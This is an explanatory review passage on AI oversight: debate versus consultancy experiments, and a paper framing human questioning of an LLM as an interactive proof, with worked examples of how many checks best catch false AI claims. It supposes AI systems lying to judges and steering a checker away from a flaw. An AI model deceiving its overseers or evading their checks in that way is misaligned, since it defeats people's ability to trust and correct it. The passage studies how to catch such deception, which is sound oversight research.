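The evidence for debate is weaker than the gain of 16 points suggests. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, so regression to the mean may explain part of its rise. After the sessions it was only about nine points ahead, with a standard error of about 7.6. Still, the result agrees with the two larger experiments on QuALITY, in which judges did about ten points better with human debaters, or with strong AI debaters, than with a consultant.

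### Questioning an AI as an interactive proof

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a judge in a consultancy catches more lies by asking more questions. In an interactive proof, an idea from computer science, a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions that a liar is unlikely to keep answering successfully. The verifier in the classical theory is an algorithm that never makes a mistake, and the paper replaces it with a fallible person.

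The claim stays the same throughout the review. In each round, the person picks a detail to check, the AI supplies it, and the person checks it. If a check fails, the person rejects the claim and the review ends. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. If the rounds run out first, the person rejects the claim.

Because a claim has to pass every check, each additional check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted. It also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected, since the AI may answer badly or the person may make a mistake.

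Suppose, using invented figures, that a true claim passes each check 95% of the time and a false one 60% of the time, whatever happened in earlier rounds. After n checks, the person accepts a true claim with probability 0.95ⁿ and a false one with probability 0.6ⁿ. The last column assumes that half of all claims are true.

| Checks | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct decisions |
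|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 60% | 68% |
| 3 | 86% | 22% | 82% |
| 5 | 77% | 8% | 85% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% | 80% |
| 15 | 46% | 0.05% | 73% |

The person's accuracy peaks at five checks and then falls, because the person keeps rejecting true claims when hardly any false ones are left to catch. Accuracy drops in this example even though the person never gets tired or falls for a persuasive argument.

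A useful review therefore has both a minimum and a maximum length. Accepting at most 5% of false claims requires at least six checks. Accepting at least 70% of true claims allows at most six, so only a review of exactly six checks meets both targets. If the second target is 80%, it allows at most four checks, and no length meets both. Better checking widens the range. If true claims passed each check 98% of the time, any length from six to eleven checks would meet the 5% and 80% targets.

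The best length also depends on how often the AI is right. If 90% of its claims are true, a person who accepts everything is right 90% of the time, and a single check lowers that to 89.5%. Checking would still be worthwhile if accepting a false claim did much more damage than rejecting a true one.

### When a failed check does not end the review

Accuracy falls in this example because a single failure is enough to reject the claim. Suppose instead that the person makes 15 checks and accepts the claim if at least 13 succeed. With the same pass rates, they would accept 96% of true claims and 3% of false ones, and get about 97% of decisions right. Under a rule like this, more checks keep improving accuracy, as more evidence does in the simple drift-diffusion model.

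Judges in debates can overlook one bad answer, so a debater can recover in the next round. However, Michael's team found that judges usually decided against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. Rejecting a claim after one failed check makes sense when the failure proves the claim false, but a person who might have made a mistake in the check should repeat it first.

Neither rule works unless false claims fail checks more often than true ones. In one of Zhang's examples, an organiser checks an AI's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Suppose there are 20 requirements, a faulty schedule breaks just one, and the organiser gets 5% of checks wrong. If the organiser checks five requirements at random and rejects the schedule if any check fails, they accept 77% of sound schedules and 59% of faulty ones. If they check all 20, they accept only 2% of faulty schedules, but also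 only 36% of sound ones.

The random choice stops the AI from steering the organiser away from the conflict. A judge who picks checks by instinct doesn't have this protection, and in Wen's experiment some faulty programs passed every test their judges wrote. Zhang and colleagues also count a question as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, so asking the AI to explain itself more clearly doesn't count, however long it takes.

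Several small checks can be more reliable than one large check with the same total effort, if each small check is easy enough to make up for dividing the effort. In one example, a person checks the result of multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers). Five small randomised checks meet both error targets, while doing the whole multiplication once does not. But the example relies on assumptions about how hard each check is for a person.

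Researchers have not measured how often people make mistakes on a single check of this kind. In Zhang's simulations, a second AI model took the person's place. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest only for some tasks and models. The paper also cites a 2020 experiment in which each person judged one step of an argument. People caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

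Michael's team measured how much judges learned per round in bits, which allows a rough comparison. One bit is the amount learned from being told the answer to a 50–50 question. Judges learned 0.09 bits from a round of human debate and 0.01 from a round of human consultancy. A first check with the invented pass rates of 95% and 60% would give a judge about 0.14 bits, which is somewhat more than real judges learned from a round of debate and about 14 times what they learned from a round of consultancy.
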